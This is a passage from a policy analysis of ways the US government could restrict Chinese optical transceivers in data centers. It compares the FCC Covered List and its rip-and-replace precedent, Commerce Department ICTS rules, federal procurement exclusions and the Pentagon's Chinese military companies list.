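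Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020. Carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In 2022, the FCC could therefore offer carriers only 39.5 percent of their approved amounts. Some carriers could not afford to start work they might be unable to finish.

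In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the agency borrowed it in March 2025. That was enough to cover the full approved costs of carriers with two million customers or fewer. Level 3, a larger company whose applications the FCC had earlier denied for lack of money, received just under 30 percent of its costs.

Most of the smaller carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June, they had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, or 30 percent of the program's total funding, although claims can lag behind the work.

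Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reported that in May the agency gave carriers up to six more months and did not plan further extensions. It granted four more extensions in September. According to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), most of the remaining small carriers had a deadline of November 8, 2026, but one of the four has until March 2027. Level 3 has until May 2027. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next figures are due in mid-December.

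Practical problems caused the delays. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed updates in the spring reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or had to wait for better weather. One Wisconsin carrier could not finish five towers because their owner allowed only certified crews to climb them, and the carrier's crew withdrew. Another carrier, NfinityLink, told the FCC that a supplier needed up to 12 months to deliver core network equipment because data center construction had used up the supply.

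A ban on new transceiver models would create no comparable duty for data centers. A cloud company could keep every Chinese module it owns and would have to pay for any replacements itself. Even the FCC's procedure for cutting off older models stops only their import and sale, not their use. If officials later wanted to require the removal of installed transceivers for security reasons, they would need another legal power and probably a lot of money from Congress.

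A listing would affect subsidized broadband companies differently. Section 3 of the Secure Networks Act bars them from spending certain FCC subsidies on listed equipment, starting 60 days after the listing. As worded, the bar applies regardless of when the FCC authorized the model. A rural carrier could therefore be barred from using those subsidies to buy an older foreign-made module that a private cloud company could still buy.

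### How the 2026 procedure differs

In *The FCC Covered List*, Badgi (2026) describes the main change since 2022 as a move from restricting specific high-risk suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign-produced technology. The procedure also changed.

| | Huawei and ZTE | Drones, routers, inverters and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Named companies | Product types, by place of production |
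| Who found the risk | Congress, and the FCC for its subsidy rule | Panels that the White House convened |
| Public comment before the ban on new models | More than a year | None |
| Published record | A proposal, comments and an order answering them | A finding and a staff notice |
| Time from listing to ban on new models | 20 months | Same day |
| Payment for lost access to new models | None | None |
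| Payment for removing installed equipment | Up to $4.98 billion | None, because nobody has to remove it |

The two payment rows show that Congress gave carriers billions to take equipment out of their networks, but never compensated anyone when the 2022 order stopped them from buying or selling new Huawei models. Wallsten contrasts the carriers' billions with the lack of any help for router companies, a common criticism of the newer bans, but a transceiver ban without compensation would be consistent with the precedent.

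Companies can still object after the FCC lists a category of products, but this limited form of consultation happens only once the ban is in force. Opponents of the drone listing asked the agency to reconsider it, and the Foundation for American Innovation filed comments against that request in March 2026. Goel and colleagues describe a pattern in which the agency lists a product first, then refines the definition over the following weeks and months through published answers to questions and further decisions.

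Under the older procedure, a company could point out an error in a draft before it affected sales. Under the newer one, the restriction comes first, so companies bear the effects of a mistake until officials correct it. Makers of toy drones, for example, waited from December 2025 until June 2026 for officials to remove their products from the list. A similar mistake about transceivers could do more harm by delaying data centers worth billions of dollars.

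### The case against speed

Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, published his criticism four days after the router listing. He accepts that Chinese hackers have exploited home routers, but objects that the FCC banned nearly every new model without taking comments, publishing a cost-benefit analysis or offering the industry a broad transition.

He argues that comments improved the 2022 order. They persuaded the FCC to treat Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera less severely than Huawei and ZTE, and to cover broadband handsets but not handsets with connections slower than 200 kilobits per second. The router ban, by contrast, treats a Netgear router from Vietnam the same as a Chinese company's router from China.

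Wallsten also thinks a public process would have shown that the remedy didn't match the evidence. The Justice Department found that Volt Typhoon, one of the hacking campaigns officials cited, mainly used routers from Cisco and Netgear, both American brands. The routers were vulnerable because the companies had stopped issuing security updates for old models, which has little to do with where they were made. A rule requiring longer software support might have helped more. He would combine such rules with action against specific manufacturers with documented ties to hostile intelligence services.

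This part of his argument applies strongly to transceivers. No public incident shows whether the danger comes from the factory, the designer or whoever controls firmware updates. Engineers at cloud companies could tell officials which modules accept updates from outside and whether encryption already prevents data theft. A comment period would be an easy way to collect this information. CCIA (2026) likewise wants FCC rules to address "identifiable threats" instead of broad groups of products.

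His claim that the older process holds up better in court is weaker. He cites a federal court's rejection of Huawei's challenge to section 889, but Congress wrote section 889, so the FCC's comment process played no part in that ruling. The 2022 order did go through public comment, but it had mixed success in the Hikvision case, where the court rejected its definition of critical infrastructure. The FCC's subsidy rule supports his claim better, because it also went through public comment and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2021.

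The Huawei and ZTE case differs from the router case in more than procedure, because Congress had named the two companies before the FCC acted, while no law had singled out foreign routers. Wallsten therefore overstates the comparison by calling it a "controlled experiment".

He acknowledges that the Secure Networks Act may give the FCC little choice about listing a product, but argues that the law did not prevent the agency from consulting the public on how to apply the ban. The Secure Equipment Act is the larger obstacle, because it barred the agency from approving new routers while it took comments. The FCC has more freedom with self-declared transceivers, because only its own rule would bar them and it could waive that rule for a transition period. It has already extended a waiver for router software updates to 2029, after Wallsten criticized the original expiration date of March 2027.

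Some members of Congress share the concern about oversight. In September 2026, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill to give Congress more oversight of the Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

### The case for speed

Huawei's history is also the best argument for moving quickly. The House committee issued its warning in 2012, and carriers were still removing the equipment in 2026. The removal bill was almost $5 billion, even though Huawei had a small share of the American market. Divyansh Kaushik, the policy expert who said that transceivers pose a risk, wants the data center supply chain to be "secure from the get-go", according to a Reuters story carried by the Fijian broadcaster FBC News.

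But the comment process caused little of that delay. Congress imposed no general ban on either company in the almost six years between the House report and section 889. The FCC's rulemaking on new authorizations took 17 months. Officials could have held the same public process in 2013 and finished long before most of the equipment needed replacing.

A stronger argument for speed is that advance notice gives suppliers time to get more models authorized, and any model authorized before a listing can stay on sale afterward. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, complained in 2021 that the agency had approved more than 3,000 Huawei applications since 2018, while other parts of the government were warning against the company. Transceiver suppliers could move faster than Huawei did, because they can test a new model and sign a declaration without waiting for the FCC. During a year of public comment,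 suppliers might get an entire generation of modules authorized before the ban took effect.

Wallsten replies that an urgent threat would require action on the millions of routers already in homes, which the ban leaves alone. This objection weakens the malware argument for both transceivers and routers, but it is less effective against the argument about dependence. If officials mainly want to stop data centers from committing to Chinese suppliers for the next generation of equipment, it makes sense to restrict new models and leave the old ones in place.

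The administration's conduct has weakened the case for skipping public comment on transceivers. Reuters revealed the draft in August 2026, so suppliers have had four months to prepare new models and declare them compliant. If officials choose the 3.2-terabit threshold, a comment period of several months would have little downside for them, because the banned modules are not yet in volume production.

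### What the precedent supports

The Huawei and ZTE restrictions most clearly support listing companies by name. The FCC has banned new models from named Chinese companies on security grounds while leaving existing models on sale, under the same rule that would apply to transceivers. An entry for Innolight and Eoptolink could use much of the Huawei wording, though it might not cover an American company that licensed Innolight's designs. The entry for DJI and Autel does cover joint ventures and licensing partners, as Mondaq explains, but that coverage comes from section 1709, and Congress has passed no such law for transceivers.

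The Huawei and ZTE precedent gives much less support to listing a whole category of equipment. Before the FCC put the two companies on the Covered List, Congress had named them in a statute and the FCC had written a detailed order about each. To ban all foreign-produced transceivers, officials would have to rely on listings from the past year, which cover drones, routers, inverters and robots.

The precedent helps the government somewhat on evidence. Corrigan describes an FBI investigation which found that Huawei equipment near US military bases could capture and disrupt sensitive Defense Department communications, although investigators disclosed no proof that it had done so. Officials could therefore say they acted against Huawei because of what its equipment could do, without waiting for a confirmed attack. They could also cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every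 Chinese organization to assist state intelligence work and so applies to Innolight as much as to Huawei. But the FBI had examined specific equipment in specific places, and nobody has published a comparable study of transceivers.

The older restrictions offer little support for the argument about dependence. Corrigan found that, as of February 2024, US policy on buying Chinese technology had focused almost exclusively on cybersecurity and had largely not addressed economic dependence. A transceiver finding based mainly on dependence would need the drone finding as its precedent instead.

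Corrigan also stresses that the same compromised device poses very different risks at a military base and at a rural elementary school. The early FCC measures against Huawei partly reflected this difference because they concerned subsidized public networks. A private cluster that trains AI models is further from that purpose, and officials would need to explain why a compromised module there endangers the country and not just its owner.

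The economic circumstances are almost the opposite of those in the Huawei case. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei by the time the FCC acted, so the 2022 order cost them little. Chinese companies supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers, and the buyers include the country's largest technology companies. Officials can use the Huawei case to judge how expensive it is to remove a supplier late, but it is almost no guide to the effects of excluding the market's leading suppliers.

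## The Commerce Department's supply-chain power

The Commerce Department was working on a rule about networking equipment in data centers more than a year before Reuters revealed the FCC draft. It planned to use a power designed to keep out technology from companies under a hostile government's influence. That power covers Chinese companies wherever their factories are, and it doesn't depend on whether a transceiver is essential to broadband. In theory, it suits transceivers better than the Covered List does, but the department put the rule aside.

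### From an emergency law to a Commerce program

The power begins with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents use mostly for sanctions. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad and declare a national emergency over it. IEEPA then lets him restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Among other things, he may "regulate", "prevent" or "prohibit" the import, use or transfer of that property.

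President Trump used IEEPA in May 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873. The order declared a national emergency over the "unrestricted acquisition and use" of technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services*. It gave the secretary of commerce the president's power to prohibit transactions involving such technology or allow them on conditions. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year.

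The department published interim procedures in January 2021 and final ones in December 2024, which took effect in February 2025. They are in part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and lawyers call them the ICTS rules, after "information and communications technology and services". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, has managed the program since 2022, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) at Commerce Moved to BIS*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the 2024 rule sets out how the department will develop and enforce bans but does not itself ban anything.

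### What the department can restrict

The program covers hardware, software and services mainly intended to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically. The definition in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) expressly includes "photonic" means, so it covers devices that send data as light.

A transaction can be an acquisition, importation, transfer, installation or use of the technology. It can also be a continuing activity such as a software update. To be covered, it must meet several conditions:

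- It involves a person or property under US jurisdiction.
- A foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property, which can come from a contract to supply the technology.
- Someone started it, completed it or had it pending on or after January 19, 2021.
- It falls within the types of technology that the rules list, which include networking hardware and data-center services.
- The technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is subject to its jurisdiction or direction.

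A foreign adversary is a government or person that the secretary has found to have engaged in a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security. The December 2024 list named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Info Tech Import Review and Restriction Procedures Updated*.

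A company counts as subject to an adversary's jurisdiction if it is headquartered in that country or if people or companies from that country control it. Innolight is Chinese, so Commerce's power would cover a module it assembles in Thailand. It would not cover a Coherent module made in Malaysia unless something else tied that module to an adversary. The FCC's category listings can reach the same result only by banning both products and then exempting Coherent.

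The department must also find an "undue or unacceptable" risk, a phrase that covers three kinds of danger:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information and communications technology in the United States
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- any other unacceptable risk to national security or to the security and safety of US persons

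The third is almost word for word the standard in the Secure Networks Act. The second lets officials make an argument that the Act doesn't state explicitly, because a simultaneous failure of Chinese modules across many data centers could plausibly be catastrophic for the digital economy.

Dependence on Chinese suppliers fits the program less easily. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021) offers some support, because it treats economic security as part of national security. But the danger it describes is adversaries exploiting vulnerabilities in the products, so a finding based only on market share would be hard to justify.

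### A case against one company

The department can proceed against particular transactions, including everything that one company sells in the United States. A case goes through these steps:

1. The department opens a review, either on its own initiative or because another agency or a private party has supplied information.
2. Staff assess whether the transactions are covered and what risk they pose, and consult other agencies. The executive order names the FCC's chairman among the officials to consult.
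3. If the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk, it sends the parties an initial determination with its reasons.
4. The parties have 30 days to respond, and the department can give them longer. They can dispute the findings or propose ways to reduce the risk.
5. After consulting other agencies again, the department prohibits the transactions, permits them, or permits them on conditions.

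The rules set a target of 180 days for a decision but let the department take longer. Its first prohibition, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, took much longer. The department opened the case in 2021, sent Kaspersky its initial determination in 2023, and issued the prohibition in June 2024. Kaspersky proposed safeguards, including outside checks on its software, but the department decided they would not remove the risk.

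The department gave four main reasons. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the government. Kaspersky's software had access to sensitive data on customers' computers. The company could use that access to install malware or withhold important updates. Other companies built Kaspersky code into their own products, sometimes without the customer knowing. These reasons concern what Russia could make Kaspersky do, so the department did not have to prove that the company had attacked an American customer.

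The ban took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply the banned products to Americans. From September 29, it could not send updates to existing customers or run its data-sharing network on their computers, and nobody could resell its software in the United States. The department exempted training and some informational services, and said people who kept using the software would face no penalty. Kaspersky closed its US business instead of challenging the decision in court.

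Commerce could use the same procedure to ban Innolight's new modules and set an end date for firmware updates to the old ones. Innolight would see the allegations and could answer them before the ban began, which no company can do under the recent FCC procedure.

The factual case against transceivers would be harder to make, however. Antivirus software runs with extensive privileges on a customer's computer and routinely sends information back to its maker, while a transceiver does neither. Officials could cite China's intelligence law as they cited Russian law against Kaspersky, but they would have to show how Innolight could reach its modules after a cloud company had installed them. Ending updates would also block security fixes along with malicious code. The department accepted that drawback with Kaspersky because customers could switch to another antivirus program in minutes, but replacing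 a million transceivers would take much longer.

### A rule for a whole class of products

The department can also write a rule for a class of transactions, which lets it cover an industry without bringing a separate case against each supplier. The main precedent is its rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars with built-in wireless links. The department asked for information in March 2024, proposed the rule that September and published the final version on January 16, 2025. The process took less than 11 months, even with two rounds of public comment.

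The rule targets technology linked to China or Russia. In comments to the FCC, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, explained that the rule treats hardware and software separately. The hardware provisions cover components of a car's connectivity system, such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi modules. The software provisions cover connectivity and the systems that let a car drive itself.

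| Restriction | Start |
|---|---|
| Cars containing covered Chinese or Russian software | Model year 2027 |
| Connected cars from manufacturers tied to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware tied to China or Russia | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for units without a model year |

Hardware got a longer transition because a carmaker can replace code faster than it can redesign a component and find a new supplier. The same reasoning would support a long transition for transceivers.

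The rule also relieves companies whose transactions pose little danger in several ways. A general authorization permits a type of low-risk transaction without an application. The department issued the first two in June 2025, for limited uses, such as cars that spend fewer than 30 days a year on public roads, and for temporary imports. A specific authorization permits a particular company's transactions after the department has examined the risk and any safeguards. A company that isn't sure whether the rule applies can ask for an advisory opinion. Importers and carmakers that deal in the regulated technology must also send the department declarations of compliance, whereas a transceiver supplier keeps its FCC declaration in its own files.

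Officials could adapt most of this for data centers, but they would need to change the definition of software, because the car rule leaves out firmware, the main security concern in a transceiver. The car rule's exclusion for older software would also be worth copying. It permits software written before March 17, 2026, as long as no company tied to China or Russia maintains or alters it afterward. A similar transceiver rule could let data centers keep buying a Chinese-designed module if a trusted company took over its firmware.

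The Alliance praised the department for consulting widely and building in exemptions, but it had an interest in doing so because it wanted to persuade the FCC not to put the same technology on the Covered List. Its example of how a listing could conflict with the Commerce rule is still persuasive. A 2028 car with Chinese connectivity hardware could be legal under the Commerce rule but impossible to sell, because the hardware could not get an FCC authorization. If officials based a listing of transceivers on a Commerce finding, they would have to copy its transition dates and exemptions into the FCC entry.

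### The shelved data-center rule

The department had planned to turn to data centers next. In its June 2025 *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised new ICTS rules to restrict Chinese access to American cars, telecom networks, drones and data centers. Morgan Lewis noted that the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which lists rules agencies are working on, included an entry called "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers".

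The entry described an interim final rule, which takes effect before the department collects comments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* also lists a proposed rule on cloud and data-center products from adversary-linked companies, which may have been a separate project. The department expected to issue the proposed rule in September 2025, after earlier aiming for November 2024. The trade-law firm mistakenly calls it an export control. The same bureau runs the export-control and ICTS programs, but an ICTS rule restricts what Americans may buy or use.

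Neither rule appeared. On February 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers. The administration had also shelved measures against China Telecom's US operations, the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile, routers made by TP-Link, and Chinese electric trucks and buses. The Standard reprinted the story as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

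Reuters's sources linked the decision to the trade truce that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had reached in October 2025. Under the truce, Beijing agreed to delay restrictions on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for many electronics. Afterward, two sources said, leaders told staff in the Commerce office that handles foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January 2026, the department removed the head of the office. The department told Reuters that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks.

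The truce was probably not the only cause. Two people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who oversees the bureau, had delayed the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed support from the White House and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department did not comment on their account.

Some of the sharpest public criticism came from people who had worked for Trump. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in his first term, said the administration was letting Beijing gain new leverage in data centers while trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths. David Feith, who served in both administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, thought the decision made sense for an administration that wanted stable relations, because China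 had made clear that it expected no more technology restrictions. Her explanation accounts convincingly for the timing, but it doesn't address whether the equipment is dangerous.

Trump and Xi had planned to hold their summit in April, but by mid-March Trump was seeking a delay of about a month, according to a headline carried with The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. He attended a state dinner in Beijing on May 14. A Reuters source had suggested that Katelyn Christ, the new head of the Commerce office, might revive some measures if relations worsened after the summit.

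The next regulatory agenda, published on July 3, 2026, gave little sign of a revival. It still listed an interim final rule on data-center transactions, but only as a long-term action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) explains that agencies may be working on long-term actions but don't expect to propose or finish them within 12 months. The rules on routers, drones, and large connected vehicles were in the same category. The department had withdrawn several other rules, so leaving the data-center rule on the agenda kept it available. The agenda is not binding, so officials could still issue the rule sooner.

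The department published a data-center rule in November 2026, but it does not restrict Chinese transceivers in American data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as an export control that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### How the two routes compare

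| | Commerce Department | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the risk | The department, after consulting other agencies | A security body outside the FCC |
| Time taken so far | About three years for Kaspersky, under 11 months for cars | One business day after the finding |
| Chinese companies' foreign factories | Covered through ownership or headquarters | Covered by a company listing or a ban on all foreign products |
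| Equipment already installed | Can restrict use and updates | Cannot stop use |
| Services | Can prohibit them directly | The import ban covers devices only |
| Maximum civil penalty | About $378,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | About $25,000 a day, up to less than $200,000 for one continuing violation |

The difference in speed is smaller than the precedents suggest. The FCC's figure leaves out the time a White House panel spends preparing its finding. Commerce could also act quickly by using an interim final rule, as it had planned to do for data centers. It filed the November chip rule on a Monday and put it into effect that Thursday. That rule rests on a different statute, but the department evidently doesn't always need a year to issue a rule. It would need a legal reason to skip the usual comment period, most obviously the foreign-affairs exception in federal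 administrative law.

The department has broad but uncertain power over equipment that is already installed. IEEPA covers the "use" of property, so in principle officials could order a cloud company to disconnect its Innolight modules. But IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property, and a company that has bought a module outright could argue that Innolight no longer has an interest in it. The government would answer that a software license, warranty or support contract preserves that interest. It could more easily defend a ban on software updates, since those involve a continuing relationship with the Chinese supplier.

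Commerce can impose much heavier penalties than the FCC. A buyer that imported $50 million of prohibited modules could owe $100 million, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. FCC fines can add up when a company sells many unauthorized models, but a single fine would be too small to matter much to a large cloud company. The FCC relies more on its power to keep unauthorized products off the market.

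Commerce would also find a ban's scope easier to defend. It could name China without treating Japanese suppliers as a threat, and cover a private AI cluster without claiming that the cluster is part of a broadband network.

### Why officials turned to the FCC

No official has publicly explained why the administration chose the FCC for transceivers. The FCC kept restricting technology during the truce, so a halt to all technology restrictions to protect the truce cannot explain the choice. It listed foreign drones two months after the truce began, and routers weeks after Reuters reported that Commerce had shelved its measure against TP-Link. It went ahead with the July listings although Xi was due to visit the United States in September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the July listings would probably test relations.

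The wording of FCC listings may have made them easier to reconcile with the truce. An FCC category listing need not mention China, whereas a Commerce rule has to identify a foreign adversary, so a rule on data centers would have named China as one. Beijing still saw the July listings as aimed at China and accused Washington of protectionism, but Trump could tell Xi that the listings applied to everyone.

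The FCC route also suits the way this administration makes decisions. Kessler was waiting for the White House to support his measures, whereas a Covered List entry based on a White House panel's finding already has that support when it reaches the FCC. Commerce's office had lost its leader and been told to focus elsewhere, so anyone in the administration who wanted to act against Chinese hardware had good reason to bypass it.

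Industrial policy is another reason. A Commerce rule aimed at Chinese companies would not encourage a Japanese supplier to build a factory in Texas, but the FCC does so by requiring onshoring plans for exemptions.

These reasons are weaker for transceivers than they were for routers. Officials expect to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, so the ban would do less to bring factories back to the United States and would look more like a measure against China. Commerce's November chip rule also suggests the truce no longer prevents the department from restricting Chinese companies. If officials mainly want to exclude Innolight and Eoptolink, they now have less reason to avoid the law written for that purpose.

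### Does the tariff ruling weaken an import ban?

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The decision came eight days after Reuters reported that the data-center rule had been shelved, so it can't have caused the shelving. It could still affect whether officials return to Commerce's ICTS program, because the program depends on the same statute.

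In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the power to "regulate ... importation" in IEEPA includes the power to impose tariffs. The government argued that it does because a tariff is a way to regulate imports, but six justices disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

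An import ban relies on different words in IEEPA, which lets the president "prevent or prohibit" importation. Roberts wrote that each of the nine verbs authorizes a distinct action, and he gave "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples. He cited a 2001 order against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in his dissent that, on the majority's reading, a president could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

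The ruling therefore helps the government more than it hurts, but the help is limited. The Court described import bans to explain why tariffs are different, and was not deciding a challenge to a ban. Roberts expressly declined to set out the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports. A later court could uphold bans in general and still find fault with a particular one.

A challenger's strongest support is in a part of Roberts's opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. It applies the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic importance. Roberts rejected exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and, at least for tariffs, for foreign affairs. A challenger could argue that cutting off the main suppliers to a huge construction boom is also a major question.

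This argument would probably fail. The doctrine requires clear authorization, and IEEPA's power to "prohibit ... importation" is explicit. Presidents have used IEEPA to block imports for decades, but none before Trump had used it for tariffs. The three dissenters accepted that the law permits embargoes, and the three liberal justices saw no need for the doctrine even in the tariff case, so five votes against a ban on this ground seem unlikely.

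Challenging the emergency itself is more promising. Roberts repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. The government argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of an emergency, and the Court did not decide whether they can. The emergency behind the ICTS program dates from 2019, and a challenger could argue that American companies' ordinary reliance on a cheap supplier is neither unusual nor extraordinary. Courts have rarely second-guessed such declarations, but a finding about dependence would be more vulnerable to this argument than a finding about malicious firmware, which would fit the 2019 emergency well.

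IEEPA also does not let the president restrict personal communications or informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied on these exceptions to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, which were based on the emergency declared in Executive Order 13873. A transceiver carries information but is not itself informational material, so its maker would have trouble using the informational materials exception.

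The department may attach conditions to a license, such as independent testing of firmware. But if it charged importers a percentage of each shipment of Chinese modules for a license, the fee would closely resemble the tariffs that the Court rejected, so a flat ban with free licenses would be safer.

Congress could reduce the program's dependence on emergency declarations. In June, Senators Tim Scott and Bill Hagerty introduced the *ICTS Supply Chain Security Act of 2026* (2026), which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover technology supply chains. Until such a bill passes, a Commerce ban on transceivers would last only as long as presidents kept renewing the 2019 emergency.

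## Purchasing rules, trade law, carrier licensing and new legislation

The government could also act against Chinese transceivers by stopping federal agencies from buying them, taxing or limiting imports under two trade laws, or restricting the Chinese carriers that operate networks in the United States. Congress could also pass a new law, and four senators proposed one in September 2026. Of these existing powers, only the two trade laws could directly keep Chinese transceivers out of a private data center, and presidents have mostly used those laws to make imports more expensive.

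### Excluding a supplier from federal purchasing

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that looks for dangerous products in government supply chains. The council can recommend that agencies stop buying a company's products or remove those they already have. The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can then issue that recommendation as an order, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains. Each official's orders apply to a different part of the government.

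The council must find that a supply-chain risk exists, which the law defines roughly as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add an unwanted function to it or use it to extract data. That definition fits concerns about malicious firmware well, but not concerns about dependence on Chinese suppliers. The council must also notify the company, which has 30 days to respond.

A FASCSA order bars agencies from buying the excluded products or renewing a contract for them, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. It also bars contractors from supplying the products or using them to perform a contract the order covers. Contractors must check for new orders at least every three months.

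A cloud company could still use Innolight modules in its commercial clusters, as long as it kept them out of the systems it runs for those agencies. Section 889 is stricter because it also limits federal dealings with contractors that use banned equipment in their private business.

The director of national intelligence issued the first public order in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The order barred the intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. It also required Acronis products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from systems that handle especially sensitive intelligence. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes that the order covers the company's affiliates and that other agencies can adopt it.

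The public entry includes no explanation of why Acronis is dangerous, as National Law Review observed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the entry refers to a government notice to the company and has no end date. Other buyers would learn very little from a similar order against Innolight about which modules to avoid. News coverage through early December 2026 mentions no order against a transceiver maker.

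The council could matter more as a source of findings for the FCC, which can base listings on the council's determinations under the Secure Networks Act. If the council specifically determined that Innolight's modules posed an unacceptable risk, and the modules met the Act's other conditions, the resulting FCC listing would keep new models from private buyers too.

This route would also avoid the doubt about whether a White House panel qualifies under the Act, because Congress created the council by law. It would probably be slower, especially if officials followed the council's usual practice of hearing from the company first.

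### What the Chinese military companies list forbids

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H. The list then had 188 entries, 80 of them parent companies and the rest subsidiaries, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. California Insider's *US Flags Alibaba, Baidu, BYD for Allegedly Aiding Chinese Military* reported that the Pentagon had posted a largely similar list in February and withdrawn it the same day without explanation.

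According to DLA Piper (2026), to list a company, the Pentagon must determine that the company has ties to Chinese military, security or industrial policy organizations and operates directly or indirectly in the United States. Deputy Secretary Feinberg made that determination for the June list. Because the test concerns a company's connections, the Pentagon did not have to examine what an Innolight module can do.

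The listing mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) reports that section 805 of a 2023 defense law has barred the Pentagon from signing new contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026. A second restriction, on buying their products through other suppliers, takes effect in June 2027, according to B2B News (2026).

The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* took this to mean that American companies will be unable to use Innolight components in any product for the military. That probably overstates the effect, because section 805 exempts components, meaning items the government receives as part of a larger product. A distributor could not sell loose Innolight modules to the Pentagon after June 2027, but a switch maker could probably still sell it a switch containing Innolight optics.

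Private buyers face no such restriction. A cloud company, even one with Pentagon contracts, may still import, buy and install Innolight modules, provided it doesn't supply them to the Pentagon in a way that section 805 forbids.

Another rule makes it harder for Innolight to defend itself in Washington. Since June 30, the Pentagon may not contract with a company that employs a lobbyist who also works for a company on the Section 1260H list, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The rule extends to the contractor's parent company and subsidiaries. A lobbying firm that represented Innolight would therefore risk losing its defense clients, which leaves American buyers such as Microsoft to make much of the case against a transceiver ban.

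Morrison Foerster also warned that companies on the Pentagon's list may be more likely to be added to a separate Treasury Department list, which bars Americans from investing in their publicly traded securities. A Treasury listing would hurt Innolight's shareholders but would not stop imports of its modules.

Innolight disputed the Pentagon's designation, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). It can appeal to the department and has good reason to, because 90 percent of its 2025 revenue came from outside China.

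Politicians have used the listing to argue for broader restrictions. In June, the House Select Committee on China published Moolenaar's call for American companies and governments to cut ties with the newly listed firms. The committee has also argued on social media that a company on the Pentagon's list should not be wiring American data centers, according to a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne. The listing gives that argument some official backing, but it isn't evidence that the modules are unsafe.

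### The Senate bill on Chinese transceivers

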